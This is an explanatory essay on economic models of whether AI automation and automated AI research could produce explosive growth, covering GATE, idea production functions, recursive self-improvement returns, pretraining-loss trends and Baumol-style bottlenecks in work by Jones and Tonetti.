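Present methods tie up 2.5 years of output in capital. Growth in this economy can be so fast mainly because, as the more technical *AI industrial takeoff* explains, production has shifted to the sectors that matter most for growth. The economy makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, and few of the consumer goods and services that make up most of today's output. Binder also measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP. The estimate is therefore good evidence that heavy industry could grow very fast without human labour, but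 weaker evidence about the 30% benchmark, which includes services such as haircuts and rented housing as well as goods such as steel.

The start would be slower in any case, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. In Binder's simulation of the build-out, electricity generation doubles in about four years (19% growth a year) and again in another two (41% a year). Meanwhile, investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* emphasises that high returns could also speed up the build-out, because outside money would pour into robots and their number could grow faster than their own earnings would pay for.

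Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also estimate, in a rough research note called *The Industrial Explosion*, that the number of robots would first double in about a year, assuming current physical technology and plentiful AI to direct it. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. They add that robots should get cheaper as factories gain experience, and that the robot population might double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. This would be hyperbolic growth with b between 0.2 and 1, even without automated research. They base the range on learning curves in other industries because there are no reliable data on robots.

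Machines might also become worth building even if their price doesn't fall. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine can do all human work at a fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it profitable. If wages grow by 2% a year, the time the machine takes to pay for itself halves every 35 years.

### Cheaper computers and inputs that nobody can build

In some models, rapid growth comes from falling prices instead. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) is an early and deliberately cautious example. Output depends on labour with an exponent of 0.25, on computers with 0.02 and on all other capital with 0.5. These exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. The model assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year.

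While computers can only assist people, long-run growth is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

Once computers can do human work, they take over labour's exponent, and growth becomes

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people keep some jobs, so that human labour has an exponent of 0.05, growth is still explosive, with output doubling every 27 months. Hanson assumes that capital never wears out and that new capital can be used immediately. These assumptions have little effect on the long-run growth rate, but they make the transition look easier than it would be.

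The price of computers matters far more. If it stopped falling, growth with machine workers would be 1% / 0.23, or 4.3%, the same rate Hanson starts from. If it halved every four years instead of every two, growth would be 25%. So the 45% is largely a forecast that an entire workforce would keep getting cheaper as fast as computer hardware did in the 1990s. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience, but sensibly kept to the first. The second version was extremely sensitive to labour's exponent. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there was no steady growth rate, only acceleration.

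The 0.23 in the denominator stands for whatever the economy cannot make more of. Trammell and Korinek do the same calculation with land and other natural resources, which earn less than 5% of income. If everything else is capital that the economy can build, long-run growth is TFP growth divided by 0.05, or 20 times TFP growth. Today, with a capital share of about a third, long-run growth is only 1.5 times TFP growth. TFP growth at the recent American rate of about 1% a year would support output growth of 20%, and a rate of 1.5% would support 30%. This is the basis for one of their main conclusions, that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, even if research went no faster.

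Trammell and Korinek's result describes where a fully automated economy is heading in the long run, but only cheap machines or very high investment would get it there within a few decades. Suppose that production became fully automatic while capital was still worth 2.5 years of output, with 20% of output invested and 5% depreciation. Growth would start at just under 4% and take some 85 years to reach 10%.

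### Simulating the transition

The GATE model (its name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) covers the period before automation is complete. It links three processes:

1. Spending on chips and on AI research increases the supply of computing power, adjusted for better software.
2. Developers use some of that power to train AI systems, which widens the range of tasks they can do, and some to run them, which increases the number of "digital workers" on each task.
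3. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, part of which pays for more chips, research and capital.

An imaginary planner decides how much to invest in machine labour and in capital to make people as well off as possible over time. Total factor productivity outside AI stays constant, and growth comes from accumulating both inputs.

By default, *GATE* starts the world with $450 trillion of capital, about four years of output. (This is probably too high. *GATE* divides 27% of output by 6% depreciation, as if the economy weren't growing; allowing for 3% growth gives about $300 trillion.) Increasing a capital stock worth four years of output by 30% a year would take more than the whole of output, so ordinary capital can't start the acceleration. Digital labour has to raise output first, and the extra output can then be invested in more capital.

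Potlogea and Ho (2025) run the model, which they helped to develop, in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They find that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. In the model, growth passes 30% a year when AI can do 50 to 70% of tasks. They had expected explosive growth at some point, but not so long before full automation.

They then added three sources of friction. AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less. Investors see a 50% chance that automation will stall at 30% of tasks. Workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work, which leaves the remaining tasks short of labour. With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

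Automating less than a third of tasks can lead to such growth even though the model treats every task as essential, but its equations suggest that growth would fade if automation stopped there. If AI labour were unlimited in 30% of tasks and people moved to the others, output would end up about 2.5 times as large once capital had caught up. With 50% of tasks automated, it would be 5.8 times as large, and with 70%, 21 times. Growing 2.5-fold in five years takes about 20% a year. The simulated economy grows fast at 30% automation because it passes that point quickly.

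Speed in turn depends on investment, the part of the model Potlogea and Ho trust least. Under its default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres. The figure is so high because full automation could replace labour now worth about $50 trillion a year, so bringing it forward even slightly justifies enormous investment. Allowing for investors' caution and for benefits they don't capture lowers the figure only from 24% of output to 15%. Potlogea and Ho suggest that fear of regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots, or conformity may explain the remaining gap with actual investment, but they cannot identify the main cause.

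They still take the results as some evidence that AI could speed up growth a great deal, and that the world is investing too little in it. But the gap between actual and assumed investment seems to weaken the results more than this suggests. If actual investment is a small fraction of what the model assumes, the economy will reach each level of automation later and pass through it more slowly, so growth at 30% or 50% automation will be lower too. The model also treats manual and cognitive tasks alike, so more computing power eventually automates plumbing as well as accounting, without anyone having to build the robots separately. On the other hand, the model leaves out AI's effect on research, which may make its growth estimates too low and probably explains why growth levels off after full automation.

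*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, simulated an economy in which AI agents can completely replace workers and researchers. Across thousands of runs with different assumptions, growth averaged only 4 to 6% a year up to 2045, although in some runs it was explosive. In about 2% of runs, the economy grew more slowly than one where AI remained a tool for people, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing could support and what share of output went into computing.

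## How automated research could make growth accelerate

Most of the growth in those models comes from building more machines, and little comes from new ideas. Automated research could make growth accelerate by restoring the feedback loop between output and ideas, which falling birth rates broke. But ideas also get harder to find, so growth accelerates only if AI labour expands fast enough to compensate.

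### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation for how much new technology a given amount of research yields. A common version, which Charles Jones published in 1995, is

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

A is technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. If the exponent λ is 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast. If it is lower, the rate less than doubles because they partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. Each doubling of technology halves the growth that a fixed number of researchers can produce if β is 1, and cuts it to an eighth if β is 3.

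Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing how fast technologies improved with how much research this took. In their best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers. Research effort therefore grew by about 7% a year while chips improved by 35% a year, and 7 divided by 35 gives a β of 0.2. Their estimate for the American economy as a whole is 3.1.

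With λ at 1, technology can grow at a steady rate only if research effort grows β times as fast. For TFP to grow by 1% a year, research effort has to grow by 3.1% a year. If people still did all the work, explosive growth would require TFP to grow by roughly 20% a year, and research effort would have to grow by 62% a year. The number of human researchers can't grow that fast for long, but perhaps the number of copies of a computer program could.

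### When self-improvement fizzles

Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed number of chips, C. Let A now stand for the efficiency of the software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Then L = C × A, and the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with b equal to λ − β. If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates. If the two are equal, progress is exponential. If β is larger, progress slows down, even though the software is still improving itself. So recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, does not by itself make progress accelerate.

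The research organisation Forethought uses the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lists estimates of r based on the history of several kinds of software. The last column of this table is calculated from those estimates, assuming λ = 1.

| Software | r | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before |
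|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Training image-recognition systems | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | 0.61 |

These are narrow fields, and the estimates cover only efficiency, meaning the same results from less computing power. AI can also gain new abilities as it improves, which raises r, while a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. Forethought cites an estimate that allows for both effects and puts r for AI software at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling of efficiency took a year, an r of 1.2 would make efficiency infinite after about nine years. With an r of 0.4, the second doubling would take almost three years and the third eight.

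Forethought therefore estimates that the software loop has about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself. It puts the chance at 65% for AI that designs better chips, where r is perhaps 4, and at 80% for AI and robots that build more of them. If all three loops work together, it considers acceleration about 90% likely. These rough guesses about technology leave out regulation and anything else people might do to slow progress.

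### How the loops combine

AI is unlikely to take over all research at once. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI has automated only part of the research in several fields that help one another. The model has two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, progress in one field speeds up progress in others. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve the software so that the same chips can run still more of them. In the economic loop, higher output funds more investment in research.

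A simplified version shows how the threshold for explosive growth arises. Effective compute is the number of chips, times the performance of each chip, times the efficiency of the software. It measures the supply of AI labour. Suppose it rises by 1%:

1. If AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research, research effort there rises by f_S %. With diminishing returns of β_S, software eventually improves by f_S/β_S %.
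2. Hardware improves by f_H/β_H % in the same way.
3. Output rises by e %, because AI also does some of the work in production and in general research. If the economy spends a constant fraction of its output on chips, it buys e % more of them.

Growth accelerates if these three effects together add more than the original 1%, that is, if

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + e > 1

Davidson and colleagues put diminishing returns at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. If AI does a share f_Y of the tasks in production and f_A of those in general research, and labour has its usual exponent of 0.7, then e is f_Y + f_A/(0.7 × 3.1), or about f_Y + 0.46 × f_A, once ordinary capital has caught up with output.

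| Work that AI does | Software | Hardware | Economy (e) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% of all tasks everywhere | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 17% of software and hardware research | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 20% of hardware research only | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1.3 |

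The first three rows show the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues' estimates imply. They are surprisingly low because β_H is only 0.2, which makes each percentage point of automation in hardware research count five times as much as a point in software research. If diminishing returns in hardware were as steep as in software, AI would have to do half of all software and hardware research instead of 17%. The figure of 0.2 describes several decades in which engineers kept shrinking transistors, and it may not hold as they approach physical limits.

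The thresholds also depend on how well AI labour can make up for the tasks it cannot do. In the simplified version, a laboratory where AI does 20% of the tasks can always speed up by running more AI, however slowly people do the other 80%. If the human tasks held up the rest, a constant 20% would not be enough. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

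### How long an explosion would take

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, that reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere. The 5% seems to matter because, as the table shows, fully automating software research puts progress exactly on the boundary between exponential and accelerating growth, so a little automation elsewhere is enough to make growth accelerate.

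An economy could pass the threshold and still be centuries from an explosion. If AI helps only with hardware research, b equals f_H − 0.2 in the earlier formula for hyperbolic growth, 1/(b × g). If chips also start out improving at their historical rate of 35% a year, the formula gives the number of years until their performance would become infinite.

| Share of hardware research that AI does | Years until infinite performance |
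|---|---|
| 21% | 286 |
| 25% | 57 |
| 50% | 9.5 |
| 100% | 3.6 |

The condition shows only whether the growth rate rises or falls. The date also depends on how far the economy is past the threshold, how fast technology is already improving, and when AI takes over each additional task. The six-year figure therefore comes from the simulation's assumptions about automation and the pace of progress, and the condition can't confirm it.

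Even then, a singularity in effective compute might take time to appear in GDP. In the last row of the table of thresholds, a 1% rise in effective compute raises output by only about 0.07%. For output to grow by 30% a year, effective compute would have to grow about 36-fold a year, even if general research and ordinary capital kept up. Effective compute would eventually grow that fast on its way to a singularity, but AI could improve very rapidly for years before economic growth became explosive. If AI did more of the work in production, slower growth in effective compute would be enough.

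### Why faster research might add little by 2030

Anton Korinek, who co-wrote that model, also co-wrote a study in which automated research hardly matters. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI developer Anthropic, models the American economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Research receives the same share of output with or without AI, so the research budget is also 32% higher, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger.

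A larger research budget raises the growth rate of ideas, which is low to begin with. If output is 5% higher, ideas accumulate at most 5% faster, which would raise TFP growth from 1.00% to at most 1.05% a year. This extra growth accumulates slowly and fades as ideas get harder to find. With diminishing returns of 2.86 (Bloom and colleagues' 3.1, converted to the model's units), a permanent 1% rise in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by 0.35%. Even the much larger budget in the extreme scenario would raise it by only about 10%, over decades.

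Three assumptions in Korinek and colleagues' model separate this result from the six-year singularity. First, all research is a single field with steep diminishing returns, whereas Davidson and colleagues model software and hardware separately, each with much milder diminishing returns. Second, AI adds to research only by making the whole economy more productive, so the supply of research can't multiply the way the number of AI researchers could. Third, new ideas don't improve AI or automate anything. The scenarios fix the progress of AI in advance, including any gains from recursive self-improvement.

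Korinek and colleagues say that their model cannot produce a singularity and that its estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. General research contributes little in both models. In the simplified version above, with 13% of all tasks automated, it contributes only about 0.06 of the total of 1.0, because its diminishing returns are steep. Nearly all the feedback comes from chips, software and investment. Their finding is therefore good evidence that faster research in medicine or materials would do little for growth by 2030, but it is little evidence against an explosion in AI itself, because their model assumes that cannot happen.

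### How fast the loop can go round

The equations for self-improvement treat progress as continuous. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help to build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that people modelling self-improvement have neglected it. A finite number of improvements, however large, can't produce infinite progress, so a singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero, fast enough that the sum of all the generation times is finite.

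An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) shows how automated research could make growth accelerate. Suppose AI researchers run on chips whose speed doubles in two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and the whole series takes four years. But if no doubling could take less than three months, because factories need time to make the new chips, growth in chip speed would stop accelerating at 16-fold a year.

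Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process can take decades, and designing better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, can take months. An AI system could redesign the software tools around it within seconds, but these are a small part of what makes it good at research. Ord therefore considers it plausible that progress will be exponential while people do the research, accelerate as AI takes over, become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off.

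Ord also criticizes the form of the equations. When the growth rate depends on a power of A, as in the idea production function, growth that accelerates indefinitely always ends in a singularity. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead, growth still accelerates, but A remains finite at every date, which makes it a Type I explosion. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would therefore not show that a singularity was coming.

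These criticisms weaken the case for infinite output at a finite date more than the case for 30% annual growth, which does not require a singularity. Sixteenfold annual improvement in AI could have enormous economic effects, and Ord himself warns that research running only ten times faster could be dangerous. He also notes that models like that of Davidson and colleagues cover only efficiency. AI researchers in these models become more numerous but not more intelligent, so the models may understate what would happen in this respect.

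Ord's argument weakens the conclusions we can draw from measurements. Whether a singularity occurs depends on returns and generation times at every stage of progress, so an r above one today is only limited evidence that a singularity is coming. Measurement is also difficult near the threshold, where small errors in r completely change the predicted outcome.

### What AI developers have measured

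In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss since 2022. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that this loss is the key to understanding progress in AI, because other methods mostly use the intelligence that pretraining creates. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki thinks a similar rapid series of advances in pretraining itself is conceivable as soon as 2027.

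Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had measured for its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In their analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

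The cause need not be AI doing research. According to *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, in about March 2026, it could apply two years of human research and a large amount of unused computing power all at once. gw isn't certain that this explanation is right, but treats it as the default.

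OpenAI's figures give this some support. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, about as much as the fitted line falls from 2022 to early 2026. Progress after GPT-4 must therefore have been very slow for a while, which makes the later recovery look steeper. A ratio of seven probably overstates how much faster progress is now than it was before the slowdown.

OpenAI's losses depart from their trend, but two broader indexes of AI capability do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use additional output. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published that company's loss curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He cautions that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later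 stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, though one of its four measures shows no change. The LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Many people credit the later change to AI agents that help with research. But each company sped up only once, by a similar factor, so the industry as a whole did not double its speed twice, and Anthropic may just have benefited later from the same training methods.

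More direct evidence exists but is mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

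Showing that the feedback outweighs diminishing returns would require data on how much research and computing power went into each improvement, but OpenAI's loss record gives only the improvements. A company can make faster progress by spending more, without any feedback from AI. The feedback could also already be strong enough to accelerate progress, with effects still too small to see.

None of this is yet evidence about GDP. A model that predicts OpenAI's code better produces nothing until someone uses it, and nobody knows how many more tasks AI can do each time the loss falls by 0.1. Cheaper AI labour will also raise total output much only if those tasks make up a large enough part of the economy. In 2026, while OpenAI's prediction loss was falling seven times as fast as before, the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by only 3.1%.

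## How tasks that resist automation slow growth

AI can get much better at some tasks without adding much to output, because production also needs the tasks that AI cannot do. How much those tasks slow growth depends on how easily the economy can manage with less of them and how long they resist automation.

### A two-task economy

Suppose that building a house takes two tasks, drawing plans and laying bricks, and that AI takes over drawing the plans. Extra plans help only to the extent that they can make up for a shortage of bricklaying. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace the other. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If plans become 10% cheaper relative to bricklaying, and builders respond by using about 5% more plans per brick laid, σ is about 0.5.

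Write P for plans and B for bricklaying. Start both at one, with half of all spending going to each. The standard equation is

Y = (0.5 × P^ρ + 0.5 × B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 2/(1/P + 1/B). The table shows how output changes as plans increase while bricklaying stays at one.

| σ | Output with ten times the plans | Output with unlimited plans |
|---|---|---|
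| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | infinite |
| 2 | 4.3 | infinite |

With σ below one, both tasks are essential. If σ is 0.5, adding plans can at most double output. If it is 0.3, the first tenfold increase in plans brings nearly all of the possible gain. Economists call an essential task that improves slowly a weak link. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones using this example. Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal.

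### Why spending moves to the slow tasks

When σ is below one, a task that becomes cheaper also becomes a smaller part of the economy, because its price falls by a larger factor than its quantity rises. If σ is 0.5 and the number of plans rises tenfold, the share of spending that goes to plans falls from a half to one eleventh.

The economist William Baumol described this shift in spending in the 1960s, and it is now known as Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would leave for other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

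Overall growth slows because each task contributes in proportion to its share of spending. Suppose the supply of plans grows by 30% a year and bricklaying by 1%, again with σ at 0.5. Output grows by 14% in the first year, 2.7% in the eleventh and 1.1% in the twenty-first. By then the supply of plans is still growing by 30% a year, but plans account for almost none of the spending.

### What happened with computers

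Computing is the best historical test of this. Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the early 1970s. Its user is not 100 million times as productive, though. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person kept growing at its usual rate of about 2% a year. Anyone told in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have predicted faster growth.

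The share of income going to the owners of computers and other information technology has also stayed small. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that this share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in American private business in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. They take this as evidence that σ is below one.

The inference is reasonable, but the share is an imperfect measure of σ, because cheaper computing lowers it while using computers for more tasks raises it. New uses seem to have had the larger effect in the 1990s, and falling prices since then. *Data-Driven Automation* finds that the spread of machines to new tasks can outweigh the Baumol effect even when tasks are complements, and AI could spread faster than earlier software did. The steady 2% growth rate is ambiguous too, because inventions like the computer may have kept it from falling, as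 Charles Jones suggests.

### Making some tasks infinitely productive

Jones and Tonetti also derive a formula for the most that automating a given set of tasks could do. Put those tasks in group 1 and everything else in group 2. Let X₁ and X₂ be the quantities of each, and a₁ and a₂ their weights in production:

Y^ρ = a₁ × X₁^ρ + a₂ × X₂^ρ

In a competitive economy, the price of a task equals what one more unit of it adds to output. Group 1's share of GDP, s, is therefore a₁ × X₁^ρ / Y^ρ, and group 2's share, 1 − s, is a₂ × X₂^ρ / Y^ρ.

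Now let machines become infinitely productive at the tasks in group 1. Since ρ is negative when σ is below one, X₁^ρ falls to zero and that group drops out of the equation. What remains is a₂ × X₂^ρ, which is (1 − s) times the old Y^ρ. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If a task makes up a small share s of present GDP, infinite productivity in that task multiplies output by about 1 + s × σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5, output rises by roughly s.

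Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of all labour income, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive tasks that could be done at a computer. If σ is 0.3, their preferred value, infinite productivity in all of these tasks would raise output by about 19% (they give 18%).

| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work | Share of GDP that must become infinitely productive to match a decade of 30% growth |
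|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 99.997% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 158% | 67% |

The last column uses the same formula to find the value of s at which output rises 13.8-fold, as it would after ten years of 30% growth. If σ is as low as 0.3, automating most of the economy would not be enough to produce that increase.

These gains are too low as forecasts because they hold everything else fixed. They leave out any work that people who used to do cognitive tasks would do afterwards. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for those tasks would double, and the gain with σ at 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. The formula also leaves out new ideas. If AI did all cognitive work, it would also do most research, and might find ways to automate the remaining tasks.

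### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti's full model allows for both of these effects, and they base it on American data since 1950. Either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. The switch itself adds nothing to growth, because at that moment the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and a person would not have. This leads to a simple equation:

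TFP growth = improvement common to all tasks + capital's share of income × how much faster machines improve than people

For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the numbers are roughly

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

On these estimates, nearly all TFP growth came from machines improving faster than people. If firms had kept adopting better machines for the tasks already automated by 1950 but had automated no others, TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower. The old tasks would have become so cheap that better machines for them would have added little to growth.

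The measurement of automation is the weakest part of this analysis. No statistical agency records what fraction of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed a hundred or more tasks that were essential in 1950 and still are, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one by various dates. The instructions for car factories still refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, presumably left over from the version for agriculture. The estimated share of automated tasks rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

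The results depend heavily on that rate. When machines take over a task, workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this raises labour productivity by 1.7% / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. Measured growth is 2.3%, which leaves nothing to attribute to improvements in people or other kinds of progress. If the true automation rate were half as high, improvements common to all tasks could account for up to 1.1% a year, and machines might have improved only 0.1 percentage points faster than people instead of 3.6. In January, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the key "weak link" in their results. Their finding that automation drove most growth is plausible, but the 87% estimate deserves little confidence.

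### Two simulations of the future

The simulations add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, higher output funds more research, and the research improves machines, making more automation profitable. The first simulation assumes that machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have in the economy as a whole. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer and electronics industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

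Jones and Tonetti published the latest version of their paper on 23 November 2026, as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. The results below are from the March 2026 version, which carries a warning that its numbers may change.

If past patterns continue, growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with no acceleration. It makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines will eventually be able to do everything. After that the paths separate:

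- If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes.
- If a few per cent of tasks always need people, growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve at them.
- If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year.

The 19% is fragile. In this intermediate case, long-run growth in income per person is

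Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback. Jones and Tonetti set n at 1% and estimate Φ at 0.95. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%, and at 1 or above there would be an explosion. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero for any Φ below 1.

In the second simulation, Φ is about 2. Growth is 4.2% at the start, 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. If no task permanently requires people, income becomes infinite before 2060, so growth must pass 30% in the 2040s or 2050s. Even with this much feedback, the weak links make the explosion take almost 40 years. But the simulated break with the past begins in 2020, and actual growth since then has been nowhere near 4.2%. If machines throughout the economy instead started to improve like computers in 2027, all these dates would come about seven years later.

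The estimates also changed between versions. In the first simulation, the estimated gain in income by 2060 was 19% in January, 13% in March and 15% in Charles Jones's slides from May. In the second, the estimate of growth in 2040 rose from 9.6% in March to 13% in May. The general picture is still of an acceleration that starts slowly.

Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the essay as the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published it, writes that growth might exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of the weak links. Jones expects this to take decades, and considers it far from certain. (Jones finished the essay before going on leave from Stanford, in June 2026, to work for Anthropic.)

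### How well the elasticity is known

Nobody has measured σ directly, but economists have estimated a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of these studies, which gives 0.3, and two more recent papers, which give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that these figures are upper limits for σ because the estimates include two responses to rising wages. Firms can use more machines for the same tasks, and they can also hand new tasks to machines.

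That argument seems sound for the past. But the studies cover machinery, buildings and other traditional capital, as *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out, and AI might fit into production differently. Even among the published estimates, the choice matters. Φ is approximately

(0.5% + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / 3%

At the historical automation rate of 1.7%, this gives a Φ of just under 1 if σ is 0.3 and about 1.3 if σ is 0.5. In the second case, continuing past patterns would eventually lead to an explosion, though a slow one.

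Jones and Tonetti seem to have moved in the other direction. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026), published the day after the latest version of their paper, reports that a tenfold gain in productivity at tasks worth 1% of GDP raises output by less than 1%, while a tenfold loss cuts it by 68%. The formula gives 68% if σ is 0.2, but only 39% if σ is 0.3. It is hard to believe that a whole economy would shrink by two-thirds because 1% of it became less productive. People would move into the failing tasks or find a way round them, and the 68% figure describes the economy before they do. The effective elasticity should be higher over a decade or more, so very low values of σ are a poor guide to long-run growth.

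### Why Epoch AI finds weaker bottlenecks

In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, growth takes off long before full automation, although every task is essential there too. Two of the reasons are that workers move to the tasks that remain and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is higher than 0.3. Each roughly doubles the output gain in a simple case where AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks. With σ at 0.3, output rises 1.35-fold if nobody changes jobs and 2.7-fold if everyone moves to the remaining tasks, which doubles the number of workers on each. The long-run gain in *GATE* is 5.8-fold, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.6.

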